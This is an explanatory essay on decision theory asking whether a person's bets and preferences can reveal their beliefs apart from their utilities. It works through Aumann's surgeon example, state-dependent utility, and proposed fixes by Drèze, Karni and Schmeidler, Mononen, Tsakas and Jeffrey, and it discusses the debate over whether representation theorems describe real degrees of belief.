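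The economist Robert Aumann had put the problem to Savage in a 1971 letter, which Jacques Drèze printed in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) develops Aumann's case in detail. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what Mr Smith, a surgeon, thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A $100 bet on success is then worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him, and a $100 bet on failure is worth 1/2 × 50 = 25. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but Savage's method assigns success a probability of 2/3, so Mrs Smith might agree to the operation because she overestimates her husband's confidence in it.

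If Mr Smith reacted differently, his bets could violate P3 or P4. Suppose his wife's death would make him more cautious, so that his utility for money equals the amount if she lives but its square root if she dies. He thinks she has a one in ten chance of recovering and being home within a week, and a one in two chance of dying. With a $100 prize he would rather bet on the quick recovery, since 1/10 × 100 = 10 is more than 1/2 × 10 = 5. With a $9 prize he would rather bet on her death, since 1/10 × 9 = 0.9 is less than 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, and this reversal violates P4. If instead he would renounce the world after her death and want as little money as possible, his preferences would violate P3, and he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

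An observer can detect the cautious husband and the ascetic one, but cannot distinguish a husband who would enjoy money less if his wife died from one who is more optimistic about her operation.

### Savage's answer to Aumann

Savage replied that the example misdescribes the outcomes. Mr Smith stands to win "$100 and my wife is alive" or "$100 and my wife is dead", rather than just "$100", and he may value these differently without violating any postulate. A good argument for this view is that if an outcome includes everything he cares about, the same outcome could not be worth more in one state than in another. Only one of the rival accounts of his choices would then be true.

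But the theorem requires preferences among all acts, and the new outcomes make many acts impossible. One such act yields "$100 and my wife is alive" in every state, including those in which the operation kills her. A bookmaker can offer Mr Smith only acts that pair each state with an outcome that can occur in it, and an observer who sees only his choices among these acts can still replace p with q. We met a similar problem with the redescribed meals in the café.

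Baccelli also objects that redescribing outcomes in this way makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that how much a given sum is worth to a person depends on their health, and a theory of belief should be able to describe such people.

### What stays the same from state to state

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave an example in which the outcomes are only sums of money. Baccelli restates it with two currencies, here called crowns and marks. A crown will buy one mark if event E occurs and half a mark if it does not. A trader's utility is proportional to the number of crowns she has, and she is indifferent between winning 100 crowns if E occurs and winning 100 crowns if it does not. An observer who records outcomes in crowns concludes that she gives E a probability of 1/2.

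An observer who records the same trader's choices in marks infers a different probability for E. A prize of 100 marks is worth 100 crowns if E occurs and 200 crowns if it does not, so the trader values a bet against E twice as highly as a bet on E when each pays 100 marks. Her choices among acts that pay in marks also satisfy Savage's postulates, and the theorem now gives E a probability of 1/3.

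The observers disagree because each treats a fixed sum in one currency as the same outcome in every state. The exchange rate does not show which observer is right, because it would be the same whether marks or crowns had lost their value. Shop prices might show this, if the trader wants money only for what it buys. But the observers would then have to add evidence about the world and about what she cares about to the record of her bets.

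The economist Edi Karni therefore calls state-independent utility a convention, on which the uniqueness of the probabilities depends. The convention doesn't affect predictions of which bets a person will take, because every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits her choices gives the same predictions. But it can misstate her beliefs, as in Mrs Smith's case, and mislead someone who acts on her behalf with better information than she has. Suppose a friend choosing between the two weather bets for her knows that the true chance of rain is 40 per cent. If winning has a utility of 10 in rain and 8 in sun, he should bet on sun, which has an expected utility of 4.8, against 4 for rain. If the utilities are 20 and 16/3, he should bet on rain, by 8 to 3.2.

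One could defend the convention as the simplest one, but that defense is more persuasive for some events than for others. If the event is a coin toss and the prize is $10, we have good reason to think that the money is worth about the same to the bettor however the coin lands. We have no such reason when someone bets on her own health or her husband's. The postulates hold in both cases, so the observer has to use other information about the person to judge which kind of case it is. Proposals for separating belief from utility therefore either add other kinds of data or study people who can influence the events.

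### Null states

So far p has been positive in every state. If the person's preferences never depend on what she gets in some state, Savage's method gives that state a probability of zero. But she might think the state quite likely and not care what she gets there. For example, a woman with no heirs has no use for a prize paid only if she dies this year. She will pay nothing for a bet on her own death, so Savage's method implies that she is certain she will survive the year.

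In an example from Baccelli, a foreigner asks a local expert who will win an election. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. Any bet on him is therefore worthless to her, and an observer concludes that she gives him no chance. Baccelli calls a null event cognitive if the person thinks it has no chance of occurring, and conative if she does not care what she gets in it, but her choices are the same in either case.

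In the formula, a null state can have zero probability with any utilities, or a positive probability with a utility function that is constant in that state. A constant adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act, so it cannot affect any choice. The choices establish only that q is positive in every non-null state and less than one in every null state. They do not show that she thinks one event more likely than another, unless that follows from one event containing the other. The expert's bets would fit either a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance for the candidate.

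### Beliefs lost, utilities kept

Baccelli points out that choices reveal more about utilities than about beliefs. In every non-null state, v_s is u multiplied by a positive number, which in the weather example is 2 in rain and 2/3 in sun. If the step from $0 to $10 adds more utility than the step from $10 to $20 on one account, it does so on every account and in both kinds of weather. The person's aversion to risk, which economists measure by how sharply her utility function curves, is also the same throughout. The observer can therefore know exactly how her utility for money levels off without knowing anything about how likely she thinks rain is. As with stated probabilities, this assumes that she maximises expected utility.

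The observer cannot compare utilities between states. She can rescale a person's utilities in rain and in sun separately, just as she could rescale Ann's and Ben's, if she adjusts the probabilities to compensate. She can also add a different constant in each state. Mr Smith's bets therefore don't show how much he wants his wife to live. They depend on what money would be worth to him if she lived and if she died, so he might dread her death above everything else and still make the same bets.

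Baccelli notes that most decision theorists only need a utility function to rank outcomes and the differences between them. This is an odd result for Savage's theorem, which was attractive mainly because it seemed to give subjective probability a basis in behaviour.

### Beliefs and utilities that depend on the act

In all these cases, the person's beliefs stay the same whichever act she considers. But an archer who bets on his own shot and stands to win $100 by missing the target can miss on purpose, so the probability of a miss depends on which bet he takes. If only the probabilities vary with the act, his preferences will in general violate Savage's postulates, which an observer could detect. But utility may vary too, because changing the odds takes effort. Baccelli shows that the two effects can cancel, leaving preferences that satisfy every postulate.

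He gives an example with two acts and three states, which we can think of as a manager's choice between two projects. On the first account, her probabilities are the same for both projects and utility equals money. On the second, her probabilities and utility function both depend on the project.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Utility of $x | Equivalent sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project F pays | $49 | $25 | $1 | | |
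| Probabilities, first account | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | x | $25 |
| Probabilities, second account | 12/35 | 17/35 | 6/35 | √x | $25 |
| Project G pays | $2 | $2 | $32 | | |
| Probabilities, first account | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | x | $8 |
| Probabilities, second account | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | log₂ x | $8 |

For project F, the second account gives an expected utility of (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which is the utility of $25. For project G, it gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, which is the utility of $8. Each project is worth the same sure sum on both accounts, so she prefers F on both. The second account describes someone who expects hard work to improve her chances. With project F, for instance, her chance of $49 is 12/35 instead of 7/35. The more sharply curved utility function represents the burden of that work.

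The same can be done for every act, and the utility functions need not resemble one another. In this example, one choice between two projects is consistent with linear, square-root or logarithmic utility. If such accounts are allowed, the choices no longer identify how the person's utility for money levels off, although they did when utility depended only on the state.

This is usually a less serious threat than state-dependent utility. Nobody can make it rain, and an observer who knows this can reject any account on which betting on rain makes rain more likely. The manager's case also requires a coincidence, because the disutility of her effort must exactly offset the improvement in her chances for every act available to her. If the disutility were slightly greater for some acts, her choices would generally violate the postulates. Mr Smith's case needs no such coincidence, since his bets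 would satisfy the postulates whether his wife's death reduced the value of money to him by half or by a tenth.

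## Attempts to separate belief from utility

Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation depend both on how likely he thinks she is to survive and on how much money would be worth to him if she lived or if she died. An observer therefore cannot work out his beliefs from his bets alone. An observer who also knew how the two values of money compared could work out his beliefs, and one who knew his beliefs could work out how the values compared. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to find one or the other.

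### Lotteries with known probabilities

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified Savage's theorem by adding lotteries with known probabilities. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery to each state, and the lottery takes place once the state is known. For example, an act might give Mr Smith $50 if the operation fails and a coin toss for $100 if it succeeds. Their theorem works with finitely many states, because the lotteries provide a scale for measuring probabilities.

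An observer might use this scale to try to measure Mr Smith's belief directly. She offers him a choice between $100 if the operation succeeds and a ticket that pays $100 with probability p, whatever happens to his wife. If he is indifferent when p is 2/3, that would suggest, but not prove, that he gives the operation a 2/3 chance of success.

But the ticket may pay out after his wife has died. If he thinks success and failure equally likely and would value money half as much without her, the bet is worth 50 to him, as before, and the ticket is worth

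p(1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 50) = 75p.

These are equal when p is 2/3. A more optimistic husband, who valued money equally in both cases and gave success a 2/3 chance, would make the same choice.

The known probabilities make it easier to measure how utility varies with money within each state. But as Baccelli notes, the observer can still rescale the utilities in each state separately, as she could in Savage's framework. Anscombe and Aumann also assume that a person ranks lotteries the same way in every state. Like Savage's P3 and P4, this assumption does not rule out a husband who would enjoy money less in one state than in another.

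Some theorists measure only the product of probability and utility in each state. This is enough to predict choices, but it does not determine the probability itself.

### Influence over the outcome

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that we could learn more from people who can influence which state occurs. How hard someone works to bring about a state depends on how much better it would be for them than the alternative, so we can use their effort to compare utilities between states.

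Suppose an archer has a single shot at a target. He wants to hit it, and he practises longer when the gap in utility between a hit and a miss is larger. With no money at stake, he practises for an hour. When a sponsor offers him $10 for a hit, he practises for longer. The sponsor then adds a payment for a miss and finds that $15 brings him back to an hour. The gap must now be back to its original size, so $10 after a hit adds as much utility as $15 after a miss. If the utility of money is proportional to the amount in each state, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to him after a hit. The observer can learn this without knowing how much practice improves his chances or how unpleasant he finds it.

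Ordinary bets then reveal his beliefs. Suppose that, after practising, he is indifferent between winning $1 on a hit and winning $3.50 on a miss, and that these sums are too small to tempt him to miss on purpose. If p is his probability of a hit, then

1.5p = 3.5(1 − p),

so p is 0.7. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him either way would have inferred a probability of 7/9, or about 0.78.

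The example assumes that the burden of practising for an hour does not depend on the prizes. If the burden could vary with them in any way, the observer could no longer infer that equal effort meant an equal gap in utility.

Drèze's own model does not require the observer to see effort. It assumes that, for each bet, the person chooses the probabilities within his power that give the highest expected utility. But his influence over the probabilities is informative only if the bets can change how he uses it. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* (2024), gives a counterexample to Drèze's uniqueness theorem in which one state is at least as good as the other whatever the prizes. The person always makes that state as likely as he can, so he chooses like someone with fixed probabilities, and the ambiguity remains. Mr Smith might be like this even if he could help with the operation,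 since he would do his best whatever the prizes.

Many people whose beliefs matter to us, such as an economist forecasting a recession, have no influence over the event in question. No one can influence an event that has already happened, although people may still be uncertain about it.

### Hypothetical preferences and reports

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler add preferences about hypothetical situations to ordinary choices. In Baccelli's account of their method, the observer asks Mr Smith to compare lotteries whose outcomes include what happens to his wife, such as "she lives and I have $50". The lotteries specify the probability that she lives, so he can set aside his own belief about it. The observer can then measure his utilities using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

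Suppose "she lives and I have $100" has a utility of 1 and "she dies and I have nothing" has a utility of 0. The husband says that "she lives and I have nothing" is as good as a 0.9 chance of the best outcome and a 0.1 chance of the worst, and that "she dies and I have $100" is as good as a 0.05 chance of the best and a 0.95 chance of the worst. For him, $100 therefore adds 0.1 to utility if she lives and 0.05 if she dies. Suppose he is actually indifferent between a bet that pays $50 on success and one that pays $100 on failure. If utility rises at a constant rate with money in each case, winning either bet would add 0.05, so he must think success and failure equally likely. His answers also show how much he wants his wife to live, which can't be inferred from his bets.

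The method requires a person's hypothetical and actual preferences to agree about money within each state. If they do, it also works for a husband who would become cautious or ascetic. It can explain why someone will not bet on an event. A political expert, for example, might refuse any bet on a certain candidate. If she would care about money in a hypothetical situation where he had won, she must think he has no chance. If she would not care even then, her refusal is no evidence of what she thinks his chances are, and the method cannot recover her probability that he will win.

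Nobody could face most of the hypothetical choices this method needs. Mr Smith can't choose between his wife's certain death with $100 and a 5 per cent chance that she lives. Baccelli points out that we could interpret comparisons at one fixed probability of survival as what Smith would choose if he held that belief. But these comparisons are not enough to identify his actual belief, since he might not have adopted the stated probability when he answered. The method also needs comparisons between different probabilities of survival, and these do not correspond to choices he could make under any one belief.

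The observer must therefore rely partly on what he says. If she is willing to do that, she could simply ask him how likely he thinks success is. The decision theorist Robert Nau takes a similar view, treating true probability as a basic notion "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports". Karni and Schmeidler's approach has an advantage over simply asking, because the beliefs it finds must also account for his actual bets. The required agreement within each state partly checks his answers, but it can't show whether he has described the difference between the states correctly.

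### People without a single probability

In 2017 Baccelli argued that choices alone could never identify the beliefs of someone with no influence over events. He also thought the problem was equally serious for theories that reject expected utility. He withdrew both claims in his 2019 reappraisal.

One such theory is maxmin expected utility. Suppose a person thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each bet by the chance in that range that gives it the lowest expected utility. She uses 0.4 for a bet that pays more in rain and 0.6 for one that pays more in sun.

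If she had always used a probability of 0.5, the observer could have changed it to 0.25 by doubling her utilities in rain and multiplying those in sun by 2/3, as in the earlier weather example. With the two probabilities she actually uses, dividing by the same multipliers gives totals of

0.4/2 + 0.6/(2/3) = 1.1 and 0.6/2 + 0.4/(2/3) = 0.9,

so these are not probabilities. For any multipliers a and b, both totals equal one only if a = b = 1. The observer has no room to rescale.

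Baccelli's general formula gives the value of an act f as

Σ p_f(s)u(f(s)),

where the probabilities p_f may depend on the act. They might do so because the person can influence the state or because she is cautious, as in the maxmin example. He proves that if there are n states and she uses n linearly independent probability functions, no rescaling by fixed multipliers for the states is possible. (Probability functions are linearly independent if none is a weighted combination of the others.) He concludes that influence over events can be sufficient to identify beliefs, but is not necessary.

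The proof assumes that a best and a worst act exist, that a finite list of probability functions is enough to describe the person, and that each function gives every state a positive probability. Using any influence she has must either leave her utility unchanged or lower it by the same amount however she uses it. Most importantly, Baccelli assumes that the state's effect on utility does not vary with the act. If this effect could vary, the observer would be free to choose different multipliers for each act. Baccelli's assumption is weaker than assuming that the state has no effect on utility, but the person's choices cannot confirm either assumption.

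Mononen objects that the probability functions in Baccelli's theorem may not themselves be unique. His counterexample uses a probability of zero, which Baccelli excludes, but a similar example avoids this. Suppose a person gives rain a probability of 1/2, except when she evaluates an act that always pays nothing, for which she uses 1/4. Her two probability functions are linearly independent, but the second doesn't affect her choices, because the act is worth the same at any probability. She chooses like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and the observer can rescale her probabilities as before. The theorem therefore also needs a condition that excludes probabilities with no effect on choice. The maxmin example meets this condition, because both 0.4 and 0.6 are needed to explain the bets.

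### Mononen's identification result

Mononen uses this condition in a more general result that covers dual-self expected utility. In this model, a person has several sets of probability functions. She values an act by finding its lowest expected utility within each set and then taking the highest of these values, as if an optimistic self picked the set and a pessimistic self then picked a probability function from it. Maxmin expected utility is the special case with one set.

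Mononen's main condition is that the person's uncertainty is "full-dimensional". Roughly, her probabilities must vary in every possible direction, so she is unsure how likely any state is relative to any other. An observer can then use her choices to identify her utilities in all states, up to one common unit and zero point, and the full range of her probabilities, including all mixtures of those she uses. In a broader family of models, the observer can identify the probabilities and the utility differences within each state, in one common unit, but can still add a different constant to the utilities in each state and fit the same choices.

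In his insurance example, a person is so cautious that she judges a policy entirely by her worse outcome, whether that is injury or good health. She has $10,000, and each extra dollar she gets if injured costs her 25 cents if she stays healthy. Suppose she chooses a policy that leaves her with $14,000 if injured and $9,000 if not. If one outcome were worse than the other, she could have improved it by buying more or less cover. The two must therefore be equally good for her, which means that an injury is as bad as losing $5,000. The observer can so compare her utilities between states without assuming anything about the probability of injury.

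The same method fails for someone who is certain that the chance of injury is exactly 50 per cent, even if other events leave her unsure. Mononen calls expected utility a "knife-edge case", because a slight spread of probabilities is enough for identification. But many decision theorists think that a rational person would maximise expected utility, and in that case the method could not identify her beliefs. A very small spread would also be hard to detect in practice, because someone who puts the chance of rain between 0.499 and 0.501 makes almost the same choices as someone who puts it at 0.5.

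A range of probabilities inferred in this way may also reflect more than belief. A person who acts as if the chance of rain were between 0.4 and 0.6 may be unsure of the chance, or may dislike bets on the weather. Baccelli accepts that a unique set of probabilities may combine the person's beliefs with their attitude to uncertainty.

### Asking about something else

Experimenters often pay people for reporting accurate probabilities. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between her report and what happens. If she wants to maximise her expected winnings, she does best by reporting what she believes. But *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows that reporting her true belief is no longer best if money is worth more to her in one state than in another. The husband who would enjoy money half as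 much without his wife would again report a 2/3 chance of success instead of the 1/2 he believes.

Tsakas proposes asking about a second event, the proxy, in which the person has no further stake once the original event is settled. In his example, a man is paralysed and his wife is unsure whether he will recover within a year. He is unknowingly enrolled in a drug trial that gives half its patients the drug and half a placebo. An experimenter asks his wife how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not, and pays her for the accuracy of whichever answer turns out to apply. For each question, his health is fixed and her payment varies only with whether he received the drug, so it does not matter that money is worth more to her if he recovers.

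Suppose the wife answers 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. She knows that the overall chance of the drug is 0.5, so her probability r that he will recover must satisfy

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. The probability that he recovers after a placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1. Since a placebo should not affect his recovery, 10 per cent is also the chance she would have given him without the trial.

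Tsakas requires four conditions:

- Once the husband's health is known, his wife has no stake in which treatment he received.
- At least one result of the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- Her overall probability for the proxy agrees with the known one.
- Her probabilities for the proxy in the different states are linearly independent. With two states, this means only that her two answers must differ.

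Her choices can test the last condition if the first one holds, but they cannot test the other three. Tsakas compares a proxy to an econometrician's instrument, which also replaces a doubtful assumption with one easier to defend. The first condition could fail if the drug had side effects, or if she would be especially bitter to learn that her husband had stayed paralysed after receiving only a placebo.

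A proxy, like an instrument, can also be too weak. If the wife answered 0.52 and 0.48, the method would give a 50 per cent chance of recovery, but changing the 0.52 to 0.51 would raise it to 67 per cent.

An experimenter who cannot find a suitable proxy can make one. She collects experts' predictions about the husband and puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis. She then adds equal numbers of green and red balls that represent no prediction. She draws a green ball and tells the wife what share of the green balls represent real predictions. She then asks the wife how likely the drawn ball is to represent a real prediction if her husband recovers, and how likely if he does not. The wife has no reason to care whether the ball represents a real prediction, except as evidence about her husband's health.

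Tsakas suggests using such proxies to study political overconfidence. Supporters of a candidate may bet heavily on a win because they overestimate its chances, or because money would be worth more to them if their candidate won. Researchers who ignored the second possibility could mistake a difference in utility for a biased belief.

### Propositions instead of acts

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the impossible acts in Savage's theorem by using preferences among propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow". A person prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that the first is true. She can have such preferences even about things she cannot choose, like the weather, and Baccelli places Jeffrey in an introspective tradition of decision theory.

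Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability D(X). If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability:

D(X or Y) = [P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)]/[P(X) + P(Y)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a representation of this form. The axioms require that any proposition she does not rule out can be divided into more specific ones without end. Another pair of functions P′ and D′ represents the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

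P′(X) = P(X)[cD(X) + d],
D′(X) = [aD(X) + b]/[cD(X) + d].

Here ad − bc must be positive, and cD(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X and equal to one when X is certain to be true.

Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1 gives the following:

| Proposition | P | D | P′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Sun or cloud | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
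| Cloud | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sun or rain | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

Both accounts rank the propositions in the same order. But on one account she thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and on the other she thinks sun is three times as likely as rain.

This leaves less freedom than Savage's bets do. The factor that multiplies a proposition's probability depends only on the proposition's desirability, so two equally desirable propositions keep the same relative probability on every account. If she is indifferent between her neighbour having a red front door and a blue one, her preferences can show which colour she thinks is more likely. They do not determine the relative probability of sun and rain, or of a wife's life and death, because these differ in desirability.

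The probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound. With c = 1/2 and d = 1, for instance, any proposition with a desirability below −2 would receive a negative probability. More generally, c cannot be positive if desirability has no lower bound, and it cannot be negative if desirability has no upper bound. With neither bound, c must be zero, which makes d equal to one and P′ equal to P. Desirability is then unique up to a positive affine transformation.

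Savage's postulates, by contrast, imply that utility is bounded. As with Dietrich's measure of welfare, an observer would have to know the person's preferences at extremes that she could never fully explore. The philosopher James Joyce instead supplements preferences with the person's own judgements about which propositions are more likely, so her probabilities need not come from her preferences alone.

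## Whether a representation describes the chooser

Savage's theorem gives a probability function p and a utility function u that fit the choices of anyone whose preferences satisfy its axioms. Many philosophers have concluded that p and u are what that person really believes and wants. State-dependent utility is one reason to doubt this. A more general reason is that a description may fit everything a person would choose and still misdescribe her mind.

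In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) compare representing a chooser as an expected utility maximiser to representing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, which it isn't. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he still prefers to keep her safe, and does so. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities p and utilities u as before the blow, but these no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

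### The missing premise

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, gives the missing premise a name, Representation Accuracy. It states that if a person's preferences maximise expected utility for a unique p and u, then p and u are her actual degrees of belief and utilities. Philosophers have relied on it to defend probabilism, the view that an ideally rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Their argument runs as follows:

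1. An ideally rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, they maximise expected utility for a unique u and a unique p that obeys the laws of probability.
3. Representation Accuracy is true.
4. Therefore, an ideally rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

Without the third step, we could conclude only that a rational person chooses like someone whose beliefs obey those laws. That is enough to predict her choices, but not to find out what she believes or wants.

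Christensen argues that Representation Accuracy must be more than an observed regularity to support probabilism. If psychologists discovered that only people with paranoid delusions had consistent preferences, that would not make paranoia rational. A reliable regularity would be enough for an observer who only wants to measure beliefs, but establishing it would require evidence about people's beliefs from a source other than their choices.

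### Beliefs that break the laws of probability

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences that satisfy the axioms also fit degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. Take a person whose preferences maximise expected utility for p and u, and define a new measure of belief:

b(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

This measure gives 1 to an impossible event and 10 to a certain one. It also breaks the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. If E and F cannot both happen, then

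b(E or F) = b(E) + b(F) − 1.

To get the same preferences from b, we have to change the rule for valuing acts. Divide the states into events in each of which act f has a single outcome, and write f(E) for its outcome in event E. The new value of f is

Σ [b(E)u(f(E)) − u(f(E))] = Σ 9p(E)u(f(E)),

which is nine times its expected utility. Multiplying every value by nine doesn't change their order, so b with the new rule gives the same preferences as p with the old one.

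Suppose that p is 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for sun, so b is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for sun. One bet has a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and another has a utility of 4 if it is sunny and 0 otherwise. The usual account values the bets at 3 and 2.8. Zynda's account values them at 37 − 10 = 27 and 29.2 − 4 = 25.2. The person prefers the bet on rain on both accounts.

The old rule would not work with b. A sure utility of 3.1 would be worth 10 × 3.1 = 31 if we treated all weather as one event, but 3.7 × 3.1 + 7.3 × 3.1 = 34.1 if we counted rain and sun separately. Under the new rule, it is worth 27.9 either way.

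Unlike the state-dependent rivals, Zynda's account keeps the person's utilities the same. It also ranks events by likelihood in the same order as p. The theorem's uniqueness clause does not exclude it, because the clause covers only probability functions used in the expected utility formula. Zynda concludes that the theorems can support probabilism only if we give up full realism about degrees of belief, treat them as purely qualitative, or find some other reason, such as simplicity, to say that p is the true description.

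### Defining belief and utility by the theorem

We might try to supply the missing premise by treating the theorem as an account of what degrees of belief and utilities are. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this account fails whether we take it as an empirical claim or as a definition.

The idea that a representation describes the chooser, taken as an empirical claim about real people, conflicts with how they behave. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Dieters eat cake they know they will regret. One could say that a bargain on groceries is especially satisfying, or that the dieter's utilities change when he sees the cake. But Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility has to include every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it is just "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". It no longer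 represents what the dieter wants in the sense that matters to him, or to a friend trying to help him.

In experiments, people reliably make choices like those in Allais's example. In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found patterns of choice that suggest people often violate transitivity too. The theorem assigns no p and u to someone who violates its axioms.

A more modest claim is that people approximately satisfy the axioms, so p and u are roughly right. Meacham and Weisberg object that similarly simple theories, such as rank-dependent utility, predict people's choices better. An observer could adopt one of those theories instead, but it too would give her only a representation that fits the choices, and she would have to assume that the representation was accurate.

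Or one could claim only that if our preferences did satisfy the axioms, p and u would describe us correctly. There is no evidence for or against this, because psychologists have never studied such people. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. But we might still have those desires and act as perfect utilitarians because we had an iron will or were friends with everyone.

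The remaining option is to stipulate that "degree of belief" means whatever number the theorem assigns. Representation Accuracy is then true, but most people have no degrees of belief, because they violate the axioms. Telling people to maximise expected utility also becomes pointless, because anyone who has degrees of belief and utilities in this sense does so automatically.

These arguments count more against using the theorem to define degrees of belief than against using it to measure them. Christensen accepts that preferences might be a quite reliable guide to degrees of belief without defining them, as a thermometer can be to a fever. An observer who uses preferences this way has to check when they are reliable, and she cannot use the theorem to do so.

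### Interpretivism

Interpretivists hold that if p and u fit a person's preferences perfectly, they are her beliefs and utilities. The philosopher Patrick Maher wrote in 1993 that probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". In his view, someone has certain beliefs and utilities if they make better sense of her preferences than any others would. Frank Ramsey took a similar view in 1926, when he defined a degree of belief by the weight it gives to gains and losses in a person's decisions.

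On this view, Moriarty's mind could not produce Holmes's preferences, so the story of the blow to the head is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that anyone who rules the story out is making just the kind of assumption that needs a defence.

Christensen's main objection is that beliefs affect much more than preferences. Someone who grows more confident that there is a stranger in the house becomes more willing to bet on it, but also more frightened. If his belief were only a disposition to prefer certain bets, it would be a mystery why it also frightened him. An athlete may perform badly because she expects to fail. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective drug often improve, and no preference of theirs explains this. Christensen also argues that if we came to care less and less about everything, until we had no preferences left, we would not lose any of our beliefs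 as a result.

Ramsey replied to a related worry about feelings of conviction that what matters is belief as a basis for action. But people's bets and fears depend on the same opinions, so the same state has to account for both.

An interpretivist could accept this and look for the beliefs and utilities that best explain everything about a person, including her fears and what she says. That would help with Mr Smith, whose bets on his wife's operation could reflect either optimism about the outcome or the fact that he would value money less without her. If he lies awake and plans her funeral carefully, the second explanation may fit him better. But the theorem would then no longer settle which beliefs and utilities he has, because the best overall interpretation might not be one on which his preferences maximise expected utility.

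Christensen himself tries to save the argument for probabilism by replacing Representation Accuracy with a norm. A person who is more confident of rain than of snow ought to prefer winning a prize if it rains to winning the same prize if it snows. He argues that only p satisfies this norm for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms. In reply, Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, give another measure that does:

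f(E) = 1/(1 − p(E)) − 2.

The function f assigns −1 to an impossible event, 0 to heads on a fair coin and infinity to a certain event. Although f is not a probability function, it ranks events in the same order as p, and the norm concerns only that order.

Meacham and Weisberg attribute to Zynda the view that degrees of belief are only an ordering of propositions by likelihood. They object that we could then no longer say that someone thinks sun much more likely than rain, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. We need such facts to explain, for instance, why some bets take longer to think about than others.

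Their objection is weaker if the person ranks many events. She regards the 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. If she ranks rain as less likely than getting a sequence from any set of 308, and sun as more likely than getting one from any set of 616, then she thinks sun is more than twice as likely as rain. We can infer this from her ranking alone. We can compare two people in the same way, by the size of the largest set of sequences each ranks below rain. The objection remains strong for someone who has opinions about only a few events, and most real people have never considered such sequences.

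### The same facts on another scale

Whether Zynda's example refutes Representation Accuracy depends on whether p and b describe different states of mind. The philosopher Edward Elliott argues in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that they do not. He compares them to two ways of measuring length. On the usual scale, we add the lengths of rods that we join, so rods of 2 metres and 3 metres make one of 5 metres. We could instead assign each rod the number 10 to the power of its length in metres. The two rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these to get 100,000 for the joined rod. Hooke's law, by which the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches, would need a new form on this scale, but springs would behave the same way.

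In the same way, b is p on another scale, and Zynda's rule is the expected utility formula rewritten for that scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise suggests that measuring belief from 0 to 1 is a convention rather than a requirement of rationality. Ratios of b, like ratios of Fahrenheit temperatures, have no meaning of their own. Sun is 7/3 times as likely as rain, but to get this ratio from b we have to subtract 1 from each number before dividing.

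Alan Hájek objected in 2008 that b cannot belong to the same family as p, because probabilism is by definition about functions that obey the laws of probability. Elliott answers that a person's beliefs are not functions. Probabilism requires only that some probability function represents them accurately, and one can do so even if b also represents them accurately.

Elliott calls his view structural realism. On this view, degrees of belief are real and help to cause preferences, but what is real about them is a structure that we can write down in many ways. To avoid treating every rival theory as equivalent, he requires a systematic translation between two theories, with one rule for converting each number that measures belief and a separate rule for each number that measures utility. The converted beliefs and utilities must always yield the same preferences as the originals.

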